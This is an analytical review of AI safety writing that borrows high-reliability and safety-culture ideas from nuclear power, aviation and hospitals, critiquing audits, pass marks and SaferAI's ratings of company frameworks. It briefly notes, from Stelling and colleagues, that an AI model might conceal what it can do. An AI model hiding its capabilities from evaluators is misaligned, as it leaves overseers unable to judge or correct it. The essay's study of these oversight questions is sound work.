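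Manheim expects a safety culture to be hard to create in AI. People in a safety culture usually agree about the risks, but AI researchers do not. Workers also pay more attention to a danger when they meet it every day or could be hurt by it themselves, whereas many AI risks are rare or lie in the future and fall mostly on people outside the company. AI companies have also inherited habits from universities, where few researchers think about the risks of their work, and from start-ups that pride themselves on moving fast. He adds that the companies are not hiring people who care about safety culture, so even a well-meaning management would struggle to create one.

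Manheim identifies good limits to the analogy, but he is too generous to the industries he compares AI with. He says that airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals understand safety as a critical need and will stop everything if there is a problem. Chassin and Loeb describe hospitals where many patients still suffer preventable harm every day, despite serious and widespread efforts to improve. Perrow blamed production pressure for many ordinary accidents in dangerous industries. If those industries also often fall short, AI companies have a less reliable model to copy than Manheim suggests.

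Other industries maintain their safety cultures through checklists and exercises that deal with hazards staff already understand. Manheim's most practical objection is that most AI risks are unsuited to such routines, so companies will have to reinforce the culture in some other way. The same objection applies to the guide by Williams and Yampolskiy, since a checklist covers only the hazards its writers thought of. Still, some work at an AI company is routine enough for a checklist. Before a dangerous experiment, for instance, somebody can confirm that the test environment has no connection to the internet.

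A reader who replied to Manheim worried that such measures could become symbolic. The reader argued that a company that adopts particular practices without valuing safety will meet its targets on paper, work around them or undermine them. The reader also pointed out that Chernobyl and Fukushima, the two worst reactor accidents, came after the reforms that followed Three Mile Island. This second point is weaker, because those reforms were mainly American and the later accidents happened in the Soviet Union and Japan.

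In place of routines, Manheim suggests that companies try to identify risks in advance, hire people to attack their systems in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), and submit to audits. This creates a circular problem, because he also says that audits are most useful once a company already puts safety first. The one use he sees for them before then is that they could make it common knowledge that a company is not safe.

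## Papers that treat high reliability as a proven result

Manheim doubted that AI companies could build a safety culture, but he assumed that airlines and nuclear operators already had one that worked. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety made a stronger form of this assumption in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which they wrote for a general audience. Their chapter on organizational risks starts from the view that accidents are hard to avoid, but a few pages later they write that organizations with a strong safety culture "can successfully avoid catastrophes".

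### From inevitable accidents to avoidable catastrophes

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" begins its chapter on organizational risks by arguing that disasters happen even without competition. The space race had largely faded when NASA lost the Challenger, and the Soviet state ran both the Chernobyl reactor and the military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, which released anthrax in 1979 and caused at least 66 deaths. AI companies could therefore have catastrophic accidents even if they stopped racing each other. That argument is sound, but the chapter's introduction also claims that accidents are inevitable, which these examples do not support. Better management could have prevented the accidents at Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk. According to the paper, an ill-prepared night shift mishandled the test at Chernobyl, and the Sverdlovsk leak came from a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

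They then argue that AI is harder to make safe than a nuclear reactor, because nuclear engineers work from well-tested theory and nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks. In their example of an AI accident, OpenAI researchers were training a model to give uplifting responses. During a code clean-up, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the training encouraged what it should have discouraged. Overnight the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. Perrow would have called this a component failure, because it was a simple bug with an effect that anyone could understand afterwards.

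The paper reports that Perrow "argues" that accidents are normal in complex systems, and illustrates this with an example from Three Mile Island. A yellow maintenance tag hung over the indicator lights for a valve, so the operators did not notice that the valve was closed. This is a good example of an unplanned interaction, but like Dietterich, the paper leaves out tight coupling. The omission matters because the paper concludes that AI companies should concentrate on stopping accidents from cascading into catastrophes, which is much easier in a loosely coupled system.

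The paper adds that people often discover dangers late, as they did with asbestos and thalidomide. Human amateurs learned to beat KataGo, an advanced Go-playing program, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. These cases are good reasons to release AI systems slowly, but they don't support Perrow's theory, because asbestos does harm without any obscure interaction between failures.

The chapter then turns to organizations that run reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control without catastrophe. Its main steps are these:

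| Step | Source cited | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters happen even without competition | Histories and investigations of the accidents | Fact |
| Accidents are inevitable in complex systems | Perrow | Perrow's argument in one place, fact in two others |
| Some organizations avoid catastrophe while running hazardous technology | La Porte and Consolini; Dietterich | Fact |
| Safety culture is critical for avoiding AI catastrophes | Leveson; Manheim | Fact |
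| Organizations with a strong safety culture can avoid catastrophes | La Porte and Consolini, for the definition of an HRO | Fact |
| HRO practices could help AI companies | None | Possibility |

The Overview presents the claim about accidents as a sociologist's theory, at least in the passage that names Perrow. It doesn't say that the claim about HROs also belongs to one school in a dispute, so readers can't tell that the two halves of the argument come from opposing sides. The second citation, Dietterich's note, adds no independent evidence because it is a short summary of the Berkeley research. The note does mention that the Berkeley group was partly reacting to Perrow, but the Overview leaves this out.

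Hendrycks and Mazeika had come across the dispute. Their *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) cites the critique of both normal accident theory and high-reliability research by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009). The chapter on organizational risks cites a book by Leveson for safety culture and design principles, but does not mention her criticism of high-reliability research.

The choice of La Porte and Consolini causes another difficulty. They described staff who understood their technology almost completely, as Dulac and colleagues pointed out. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside stress that the inner workings of AI remain a mystery even to the people who build it. If near-complete knowledge helped the carriers and control centres avoid accidents, an AI company could copy all their habits without becoming as safe.

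### What a sample of successes can show

A small example with invented numbers shows why the Berkeley group's sample of successful organizations cannot establish that their habits prevented accidents.

Suppose that 100 companies run the same hazardous process for ten years. Eighty have the habits that HRO writers admire and 20 do not. Ten companies have a major accident. Those ten accidents could fall in very different ways:

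| Effect of the habits | Accidents at the 80 companies with the habits | Accidents at the 20 companies without them | Accident-free companies that have the habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Large benefit | 4 (5%) | 6 (30%) | 76 of 90 (84%) |
| Harm | 10 (12.5%) | 0 (0%) | 70 of 90 (78%) |

A researcher who studies only accident-free companies will find the habits at about four in five of them, whether the habits help, do nothing or make accidents more likely. The probability that three of these companies, picked at random, all have the habits is 51 per cent if the habits have no effect, 60 per cent if they have a large benefit and 47 per cent if they do harm. After finding the habits at all three, someone who began by thinking "no effect" and "large benefit" equally likely should raise the probability of "large benefit" only from 50 to 54 per cent.

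The ten companies that had accidents would be much more informative. Eight of them would have the habits if the habits do nothing, but only four would if the habits help. This comparison could still mislead if richer companies both adopt the habits and buy better equipment, but it could at least reveal if the habits don't work.

The Overview does discuss failures. It contrasts the organizations behind the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, which it says had poor safety habits, with successful organizations that had good ones. But it chose these disasters to illustrate the importance of culture, and it judged the culture with the outcomes already known. A fair comparison also has to count organizations with poor habits and no disaster, and the chapter happens to contain two examples.

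One of the chapter's two cases concerns American nuclear missiles. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, the Air Force kept the codes that unlocked its missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The chapter presents this as a disclosure, although the headline of the article it cites says that the Air Force denies it. The other case is the first nuclear test. A scientist had calculated that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the team was still debating the calculation on the day of the explosion. The chapter takes both cases as reasons to want a robust safety culture, and rightly holds that nobody should run such risks. But both cases count against its claim about what prevents catastrophes, since neither led to one.

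The chapter also includes a short story that shows the weakness in this inference. A chief risk officer at a fictional AI company asks for a delay because the safeguards are too weak. The chief executive replies that the officer said the same thing last time and "it turned out to be fine". Terrorists later use the company's next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The executive has inferred from the lack of a catastrophe that the company's procedures work. HRO writers make the same inference from a much longer record. Thousands of safe landings are better evidence about the risk of the next landing than one product release is about the risk of the next release, but neither record shows which of the organization's practices prevented accidents.

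### When a practice needs no proof

The best defence of the chapter is that a company need not wait for proof before adopting a cheap precaution. Suppose a system for reporting near misses costs $1 million a year, and managers think it has a one-in-ten chance of cutting the yearly probability of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.005 × $10 billion, or $5 million a year, so the company should buy the system even though it will probably not reduce the risk.

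This defence suffices only for the claim that HRO practices are cheap, might help and are unlikely to do harm. They could do harm by making managers overconfident. Suppose the reporting system convinces managers that their company is now highly reliable, and they release a riskier product that raises the yearly probability of the accident from 1 to 2 per cent. That adds $100 million a year in expected losses, so a one-in-twenty chance of such overconfidence would cancel the expected saving. The defence therefore justifies adopting the practices but not relying on them, whereas stating that organizations like this can avoid catastrophes encourages reliance.

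Much of the chapter's language is more careful than that statement. The heading above it says that organizational factors can "reduce the chances" of catastrophe, and the chapter says that HRO practices "could help". The chapter would have needed far less evidence if it had kept to this wording throughout.

Their practical advice also depends very little on HRO research. They recommend that AI companies:

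- hire outside red teams, and release models in stages so that they can fix failures before many people have access;
- present positive evidence that a model will be safe before they start to train it;
- review research for dangerous uses before publishing it;
- prepare plans for security breaches and for AI systems that behave destructively;
- appoint a chief risk officer, and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board;
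- protect their models from theft, eventually as well as the best government agencies protect secrets;
- assign at least 30 per cent of their research scientists to safety.

Of these, the authors link only the response plans to HROs. They attribute the idea of a chief risk officer to finance and medicine. The recommendations take almost nothing else from the paragraph on HROs. They leave out reporting every mistake, studying every near miss, and giving junior employees the power to stop dangerous work.

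A company gives up a great deal if it moves 30 per cent of its scientists to safety research, or waits until its current models have proved safe before training a stronger one. These recommendations can't be defended on the grounds that they require little sacrifice. They need an argument about the size of the danger, which the paper gives elsewhere.

The paper also recommends five design principles for reducing accidents. One of them, loose coupling, fits Perrow's theory. Another is redundancy, but the paper doesn't mention Perrow's objection that backups add complexity.

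### Where the authors want more than HRO practice

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside write that HRO practice is no "panacea" for AI and that companies must go beyond it to deal with new kinds of accident. They recommend a security mindset, which means imagining how an attacker might deliberately make a system fail. A carrier crew checking the deck for loose bolts, by contrast, is looking for a hazard that involves no deliberate attempt to avoid detection.

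The paper also points out that an improvement in safety can make AI more dangerous overall. Companies train models to satisfy users, which makes them less likely to produce toxic language. But users also prefer cleverer assistants, so the same training makes the models more capable and thus able to do more damage. The paper therefore recommends that researchers measure safety and general capability together, and count a method as progress only if it improves safety relative to capability.

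These limits on the analogy explain why HRO practices might not be enough for AI, but they leave the impression that the practices have been proven elsewhere. The paper complains that most AI organizations judge safety measures by "gut feeling, appeals to authority, and intuition" instead of measurement. Measurement is a good standard, but the paper applies it only to technical measures and accepts organizational ones on the authority of La Porte, Consolini and Dietterich.

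The chapter ends by describing an ideal AI company, where small failures are rare and their rarity indicates a strong safety culture. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter's call for staff to report every mistake. A company that starts to encourage reporting will probably record more small failures at first, even if it is becoming safer, while one that punishes people for bad news may record almost none.

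### The textbook

Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, opens with an overview of catastrophic risks that keeps the headings on organizational risks from his earlier co-authored paper. A later chapter on safety engineering gives accident theory much more space. It classes the Swiss cheese model of layered defences, which the paper had recommended, as a model of component failure. It discusses the limitations of such models and spends about ten pages on systemic accident models, which look at the whole organization and its surroundings. *Safety Engineering*, on the book's website, recommends books by Perrow and Leveson, who both doubted the Berkeley group's conclusions.

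The material for the opening chapter is less balanced. *Organizational Risks*, the website's page for that part of the book, has a review question on which characteristic of an HRO could benefit AI developers. The model answer is that HROs practise "surprise management" to prepare for unexpected situations. The page has no question about how anyone knows that this works. The list of safe design principles has also changed. The textbook still has a heading for redundancy, but not for loose coupling, the principle closest to Perrow's theory.

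Hendrycks writes in the introduction that he wants to replace readers' unstated assumptions with "explicit, time-tested models". The evidence for normal accident theory and HRO research is thinner than "time-tested" suggests, although both have been around for a long time.

### High reliability as support for a research code

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University applies similar ideas to scientific papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026). He argues that ordinary AI research rewards good average performance, whereas safety researchers must show that rare and terrible failures will not happen. He proposes a code of eight principles for safety researchers. They would register their plans in advance, publish failures as well as successes, keep a list of what they do not know, and have an independent team try to break any major safety claim. The strictest duties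 would apply to claims that companies or governments use to justify deploying a system.

Navaie discusses HROs late in the paper, after setting out the code. He matches four of Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles to parts of the code and concludes that the ethos of HRO theory supports his view that "extreme rigor and mindfulness can prevent disasters". Some of the matches are loose. For example, he compares deference to expertise with inviting outside experts to criticize research, but critics do not usually make the decisions. He leaves out sensitivity to operations, which has no obvious meaning for a scientific paper.

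Navaie's code does not depend on HRO research. It draws on open science, safety engineering, philosophy of science and quantitative risk analysis. He bases his case for independent checks on a review of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, and Navaie puts the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check at 28 per cent. But if the sample is at all typical, such checks are uncommon, and researchers have good reason to want more of them even if HRO research is wrong about the safety of aircraft carriers.

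A second audit, of eight well-known papers, is weaker support than he suggests. On his scale from 0 to 2, two of the four groups of papers scored 1 for independent verification and another averaged 0.75, so he is wrong to write that every group scored near zero. The scores still leave room for improvement, because a 1 means strong internal checks with no independent ones.

Navaie admits that documentation and hostile replication take time and money, and that a company which adopts the code alone may fall behind its competitors. He replies that high-reliability fields treat such overhead as a normal part of the job. This shows that an industry can get used to spending time and money on precautions. To show that these precautions are worthwhile, he would need evidence of what they achieve. He wants researchers to gather it by comparing matched papers with and without the practices, then running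 a trial in which one group adopts the code and a control group does not. Until then, he writes, people should not treat the code as a "validated intervention".

Navaie does not ask for any such test of the HRO principles. He is also careful about the analogy with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He explains that AI researchers cannot calculate towards such a figure because they lack the accident statistics and a full list of the ways their systems can fail. He therefore acknowledges limits to the aviation analogy and to the evidence for his own code, but not to the evidence for HRO research. One of his principles is that the strength of a claim should match the evidence for it. By that standard, he could say that HRO theory inspired parts of the code, but not that it supports a claim about preventing disasters.

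Earlier in the paper, he also uses Perrow to argue that researchers need organized scepticism because complex, tightly coupled systems tend to fail in unexpected ways. The theory justifies doubting a claim that a system is safe, but it gives much less reason to think that doubt will prevent an accident, since Perrow argued that even careful people miss some interactions.

In his conclusion, Navaie writes that in dangerous fields "non-events are evidence that precautions worked", and compares a future without AI disasters to a pandemic that never happens because of vaccination. A non-event is stronger evidence when the event was likely without the precautions. Suppose a disaster had a 90 per cent chance of happening within ten years without a precaution, and somebody gives even odds that the precaution removes the danger completely. After ten quiet years, that person should be about 91 per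 cent confident that it worked. If the disaster had only a 1 per cent chance, their confidence should rise from 50 per cent to about 50.3 per cent. Navaie designed his code for rare catastrophes and scarce evidence, where researchers can learn least from quiet years. Doctors can be more confident that vaccines work because they have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

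## Proposals to audit or score safety culture at AI companies

Navaie wanted outsiders to check the claims in individual research papers, while other writers want them to check the companies themselves, including their safety cultures. Safety culture is hard to audit because it has no agreed unit of measurement and its most important part is what employees assume without saying. Three proposals since 2024 differ in how they assess it. One would let regulators set a pass mark for safety culture, another would send auditors into the company, and the third grades what companies publish.

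### A pass mark for safety culture

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that a company should have to show that a high-risk AI system is safe before it develops or deploys it. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of harm. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an extreme concentration of power. The company would then present technical evidence about its model's behaviour, inner workings and training. It would also present evidence about its own information security, safety culture and emergency response.

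Wasil and colleagues devote a single paragraph to safety culture. They suggest that a company could have to provide evidence of its safety culture or receive "sufficiently high scores" on assessments by independent parties. The first option lets the company choose its own evidence, while the second requires a scale, a pass mark and a competent assessor. They list things an assessor might look at, such as training, reporting systems, safety funding and leaders' commitment to safety, but do not say how to combine these into a score or how high a score should be.

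It is also unclear what a culture score would add to the safety case. The regulator wants to know whether the risk of a biological attack is below 1 in 100,000, and nobody knows how to convert a culture score into such a probability. Suppose two companies present identical technical evidence, but one scores 60 for culture and the other 80. The second is probably safer, but no research indicates whether its risk is 10% lower or 90% lower. The proposed limits also lack a time period, unlike the reactor standard cited in the paper, which requires designers to show that core damage will happen less than once in 10,000 years.

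The paper uses Perrow's theory more accurately than Dietterich or Hendrycks and his co-authors do, since it mentions tight coupling as well as complexity. But it presents the theory as established and leaves out Perrow's point that some accidents arise from interactions nobody foresaw. If he is right, the paper's own proposal has a problem, because a company cannot list every route to disaster and its calculated risk will omit those it missed.

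Wasil and colleagues partly answer this by asking developers to prove that they understand their systems. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman's remarks on the Challenger disaster. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and Feynman warned that this didn't guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the damage. Complete understanding is a good standard for an AI model, though no company can yet meet it.

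### What nuclear review teams do

These assessments are modeled on the IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams, groups of international nuclear safety experts that the agency sends to nuclear plants. According to Wasil and colleagues, the assessors watch staff carry out procedures, read documents, interview and survey employees, and examine how the organization has made past decisions.

Combining methods helps assessors find problems that documents and managers would not reveal. A plant may have an excellent written policy on reporting faults, and its managers may believe that people use it, but maintenance workers may tell an interviewer that nobody does. Similarly, an AI auditor could compare a company's rule on delaying unsafe releases with the messages staff sent before the last release.

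However, the IAEA publication the paper cites for this process, *Performing Safety Culture Self-Assessments*, is a guide for organizations examining themselves. Insiders and outsiders can use the same interview questions, but employees may answer differently depending on who asks, and an assessment by insiders does not give a regulator the independence the proposal calls for.

The missions also do not produce the scores that the proposal needs. A review team compares a plant's practices with the IAEA's safety standards and writes recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice. It does not rank the plant against others or certify that it is safe. There are therefore no mission ratings to test as predictors of accidents, and severe reactor accidents are so rare that such a test would be hard anyway.

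The nearest evidence is a survey of American nuclear plants by Morrow and colleagues, which found small to moderate correlations between culture and performance. Correlations of that size would be a poor basis for a pass mark. Suppose culture scores correlate with safety at 0.25, and a regulator approves every company with an above-average score. If both scores and safety follow a bell curve, 58 per cent of the approved companies will be safer than average, compared with 50 per cent if the regulator chose by coin toss. The regulator could easily overestimate how much it had learned from the scores.

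A pass mark could also make the scores less accurate by giving companies and their staff a reason to hide problems. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies Leveson's work to AI, recommends non-punitive audits that cover every level of an organization. An AI company that needs a high score before it can release a product has much less reason to be frank with auditors than a nuclear plant has with a visiting team that can only give advice. An engineer who tells the auditor that colleagues ignore safety warnings might delay a launch worth billions of dollars, and the engineer may own shares in the company.

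*Auditing of AI* (2024) reports that workplace safety auditors depend on the cooperation of the organizations they inspect and often struggle to get the evidence they need. It also warns that an audit can become a box-ticking exercise, which wastes money and creates a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely.

Auditors could avoid this problem by keeping survey answers confidential and using them only to help the company improve, which fits the National Academies' view that the conversations matter more than the scores. The regulator could instead base its decision on facts that are harder to fake, such as whether managers answered every safety report and whether they released a model over a written objection. Companies could still game these measures, for example by discouraging people from putting objections in writing, but that would take more than coaching employees for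 a questionnaire.

### Auditors and the ladder of cultures

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors get secure access to an AI company's confidential information, check its claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. Auditors would examine the whole organization because a model that passes its tests can still cause harm if the company stores it carelessly or uses it internally without supervision. Auditors would read governance records and interview staff.

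The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 reflects the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential material and let them rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

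These levels measure how much confidence an auditor's verdict deserves, not how good the company's culture is. An auditor with very good access might establish beyond doubt that a company has a terrible culture, and a favourable verdict could deserve little confidence if the auditor had poor access. *Affirmative safety* asks for a high score without saying how sure the assessor must be. A regulator would need to know both the score and how sure the assessor is of it.

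Brundage and colleagues treat safety culture as slow to change, so auditors would examine it in depth from time to time, with extra reviews after a serious incident or a new release. Automated tools would monitor things that change daily, such as how a model responds to users. This is probably right for a stable company. If a company doubles its staff in a year or loses its head of safety, its culture could change much faster, so those events might deserve a review too.

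In an appendix about other industries, the paper says that research "identifies a progression" of cultures from pathological to generative. These terms come from the sociologist Ron Westrum, who sorted organizations by how they treat information, especially bad news. In a pathological organization, people hide problems and leaders punish whoever reports them. In a bureaucratic one, people send reports through the proper channels, where they may get stuck. In a generative one, people look for problems and leaders welcome reports of them.

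James Reason, the British psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, used Westrum's types in his own account of safety culture. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who worked with the oil industry, turned them into a ladder with five rungs:

| Stage | How the organization treats safety |
|---|---|
| Pathological | Cares mainly about not getting caught |
| Reactive | Acts after something has gone wrong |
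| Calculative | Manages hazards through procedures and statistics |
| Proactive | Looks for problems before they cause an accident |
| Generative | Makes safety part of how everyone works |

Westrum's categories describe types of organization, which can be useful even if no organization ever changes type. Treating them as a progression means assuming that organizations move through the stages in order, that they become safer at each stage, and that a whole company is at one stage at a time. To test the first assumption, researchers would need to follow the same organizations for years. To test the second, they would need to compare each organization's stage with its later accidents. To test the third, they would need to check whether different departments give similar answers.

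Hudson and his colleagues filled in descriptions of the rungs partly by interviewing senior people in the oil industry. This makes the ladder easy for managers to recognize, and it may start a useful argument about where their own company stands. But it records what experienced managers think a safe company looks like. If they share a mistaken belief about what prevents accidents, the ladder will contain it.

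It seems especially doubtful that an AI company has a single level of safety culture. A company might search constantly for ways that spies could steal its models, address harm to users only after complaints, and punish employees who question its release dates. Because an average would not accurately describe any of these practices, an auditor would do better to report on each separately and say which teams the evidence came from.

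*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that a safety culture is "not an instrument to be deployed". It argues that culture determines which safety actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one when safety demands it, but does not perform those actions itself. An auditor could look for similar cases at an AI company by asking when a junior employee last stopped a piece of work and what happened to that employee's career. If there are no such cases, staff may have had no need to stop work or may have been too afraid, so the auditor would have to ask about times when people considered stopping work but did not.

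### Grading what companies publish

Neither of these plans has yet produced a published culture score for an AI company. SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, has produced scores, but from documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and others, which adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Three of the criteria concern culture:

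- Tone from the top: the framework contains language that makes clear the company's strong commitment to managing risk.
- Risk culture: the framework commits the company to building a strong risk culture, or includes things that contribute to one, such as risk training and safety drills.
- Speaking up: the framework contains clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees report non-compliance.

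The raters gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. A zero means that the framework does not mention the matter, 10 that it barely acknowledges it, and 50 that it deals with it moderately well but leaves important gaps. Firm promises earn more than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher gave the first set of scores for governance, which includes culture, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. The scores were:

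| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | All 65 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 24% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 18% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 16% |
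| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 8% |

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture. Stelling and colleagues also report eight for speaking up, but their table shows seven, because OpenAI scored 25 per cent.

NVIDIA scored best on risk culture because its framework describes regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and risk-aware habits in daily work. Anthropic got its 50 per cent for mandatory training in information security, which is useful but is weak evidence of how its staff treat other dangers. xAI got the same score partly for a statement that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. It is hard to see why mentioning a possible survey indicates a stronger risk culture.

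All these grades are based on published text. The second criterion is headed "the company has a strong risk culture", but under its instructions raters assess only what the framework includes. In Schein's terms, they can see the values a company professes but not the assumptions its staff share. Anyone who reads only the heading will think the score describes the culture inside the company.

xAI shows how far the two can differ. It came second on the three culture criteria combined, with 58 per cent to Anthropic's 63. Yet it had the lowest score of all 12 companies for describing measures to reduce risk, at 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues themselves report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's tests and limits, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. A company that breaks a published safety promise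 has given an outsider better evidence about its culture than a paragraph about taking safety seriously.

The raters acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes or fail to do what it promises, and that only an independent audit can distinguish these cases. They also say they check whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company could therefore satisfy the criterion by holding a safety drill that everyone ignores.

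Grading the text of a company's safety framework is still useful. Regulators and the public can learn from it in advance what the company intends to do, so vagueness is a failing in itself. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. It therefore makes sense to check whether the document contains a clear whistleblowing procedure. But the fines also give lawyers a reason to remove promises, and a company that takes its promises seriously may make fewer of them.

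Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier can publish ambitious commitments more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and scored 90 per cent on speaking up. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The score may be deserved, but it also suggests that people who share the raters' idea of a good framework can write one that scores well, whatever happens inside the company.

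Culture has little effect on the overall ranking. The three culture criteria account for 2.5 per cent of the total score, because they make up 10 per cent of the governance score and governance makes up a quarter of the total. A company that raised its risk culture score from 0 to 100 per cent would add less than one percentage point to its total. The low weight limits how much a bad measurement of culture can distort the ranking, but it also means that readers can infer almost nothing about a company's culture from its overall rank.

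Other ratings that use a wider range of evidence rank some companies differently. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI ratings, by 21 to 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues explain that they measure explicit commitments, while the other ratings include factors such as safety research. This explanation is fair, but it gives readers no way to decide which ranking better reflects how safe the companies are.

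In principle, researchers could settle this by checking which ratings predict later incidents. But with only 12 companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, much stronger than the link between safety climate and injuries in other industries. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, they would need about 120 companies. Comparing teams within a company would be more promising, since a large developer has many teams and probably many minor incidents. Researchers would need access to the company's records and would have to ensure that teams with good cultures did not look worse simply because they reported more incidents.

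The frameworks have also changed. The ratings cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Comparing scores with incidents would therefore require tracking which promises were in force when each incident occurred.

Stelling and colleagues say their criteria come from industries that "have managed risks for decades". They discuss the limits of the analogy at some length, noting that AI can improve quickly and unpredictably, that a model might conceal what it can do, and that an accident could be too large for anyone to learn from. They find that companies score poorly on governance, and suggest that mature practices exist but companies have not adopted them. They do not ask how much the borrowed practices reduced accidents in the original industries.

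### How proven are the proven frameworks?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival states, or international institutions. A smaller, newer group covers domestic safety regulation, and Hatz describes it as "quite optimistic" that regulators can adapt proven frameworks to AI. One of this group's main lessons is that AI developers need strong risk management and a strong safety culture.

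These works discuss differences between the two fields. According to Hatz, they point out that AI models are hard to see inside, that technology companies control them, that the goals of AI safety may be ambiguous, and that much of the relevant information is sensitive. They usually respond by adjusting the oversight model. Some want mathematical proofs of safety where these are possible. Others would have private auditors check governance and security under public supervision, while a public body tests the most dangerous models itself. The private auditors, whom the companies may be paying, would then presumably be the ones to assess safety culture.

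These differences all limit the analogy, but none concerns the evidence that nuclear methods worked on reactors. Hatz's review also mentions more basic doubts about learning from history. Nobody can rerun the past to see what would have happened without a policy, and a single case is a weak basis for a rule. But she takes these cautions from writers on the early bomb, national security or international institutions, and she mentions none of them in her discussion of domestic safety regulation.

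Writing on international AI institutions is much more critical of nuclear models than writing on domestic regulation. Many writers have proposed an IAEA for AI, but most analyses stress that the IAEA has had difficulty with enforcement and that software is harder to track than uranium. These objections need not apply to an agency that sends review teams to power plants, because that task differs from looking for hidden weapons programmes. Even so, the contrast suggests that writers on domestic regulation have examined their nuclear models less closely.

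Hatz defends the nuclear analogy by arguing that people often use it to supply concepts, warn against past mistakes, or make a radical idea respectable enough to discuss, none of which requires the two fields to be very alike. She accepts that directly transferring a policy does require close similarity. Her defence would therefore not cover a regulator that borrowed nuclear culture assessments and made AI companies pass them, because that would be a direct transfer.

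The optimism may also partly reflect how the review selected its works. Hatz included only works that make recommendations for AI governance or for reducing AI's risks. That was reasonable, since she wanted to know what lessons people had drawn, but it would have excluded a paper that compared the fields and recommended nothing. The agreement among the works is also less independent than it looks. Two of them, *Affirmative safety* and the paper that supplied the criteria for the SaferAI ratings, share an author, Campos, who is also an author of the ratings. Two of his colleagues on the ratings, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

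In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) present case studies of nuclear energy, aviation software, health care and cybersecurity. They argue that AI companies can become safer and reduce their legal costs by documenting how they manage risk. In the paper's introduction, they write that the case studies "demonstrate" that openness reduces the liability of responsible developers and makes oversight possible. Where they introduce the case studies, they make the weaker and more accurate claim that the examples "provide insights".

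The nuclear case has the most evidence. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Kohta Juraku and Shin-Etsu Sugawara on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where organizations followed formal procedures and overlooked uncomfortable facts. They say that this contributed directly to the disaster. But the research examines one failure in hindsight and does not compare Japan with countries that had similar habits and no disaster. Kierans and colleagues also cite a study by Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut, who worked with judges, lawyers and insurers and found that good records of governance can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and help it get insurance. The study does not show that operators with such records have fewer accidents.

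The other cases illustrate how openness might help, but they are weaker evidence, and two of them mostly describe what goes wrong without it. The paper says that strict documentation rules for aviation software encouraged innovation, but it does not compare this with what would have happened under looser rules. Health care appears mainly as a warning, because patients harmed by a medical AI system may be unable to prove whether the doctor or the software was at fault. In cybersecurity, companies have a good system for reporting and fixing flaws in ordinary software, but Kierans and colleagues argue that it will not be enough for general-purpose AI, since a dangerous ability learned in training may be impossible to patch.

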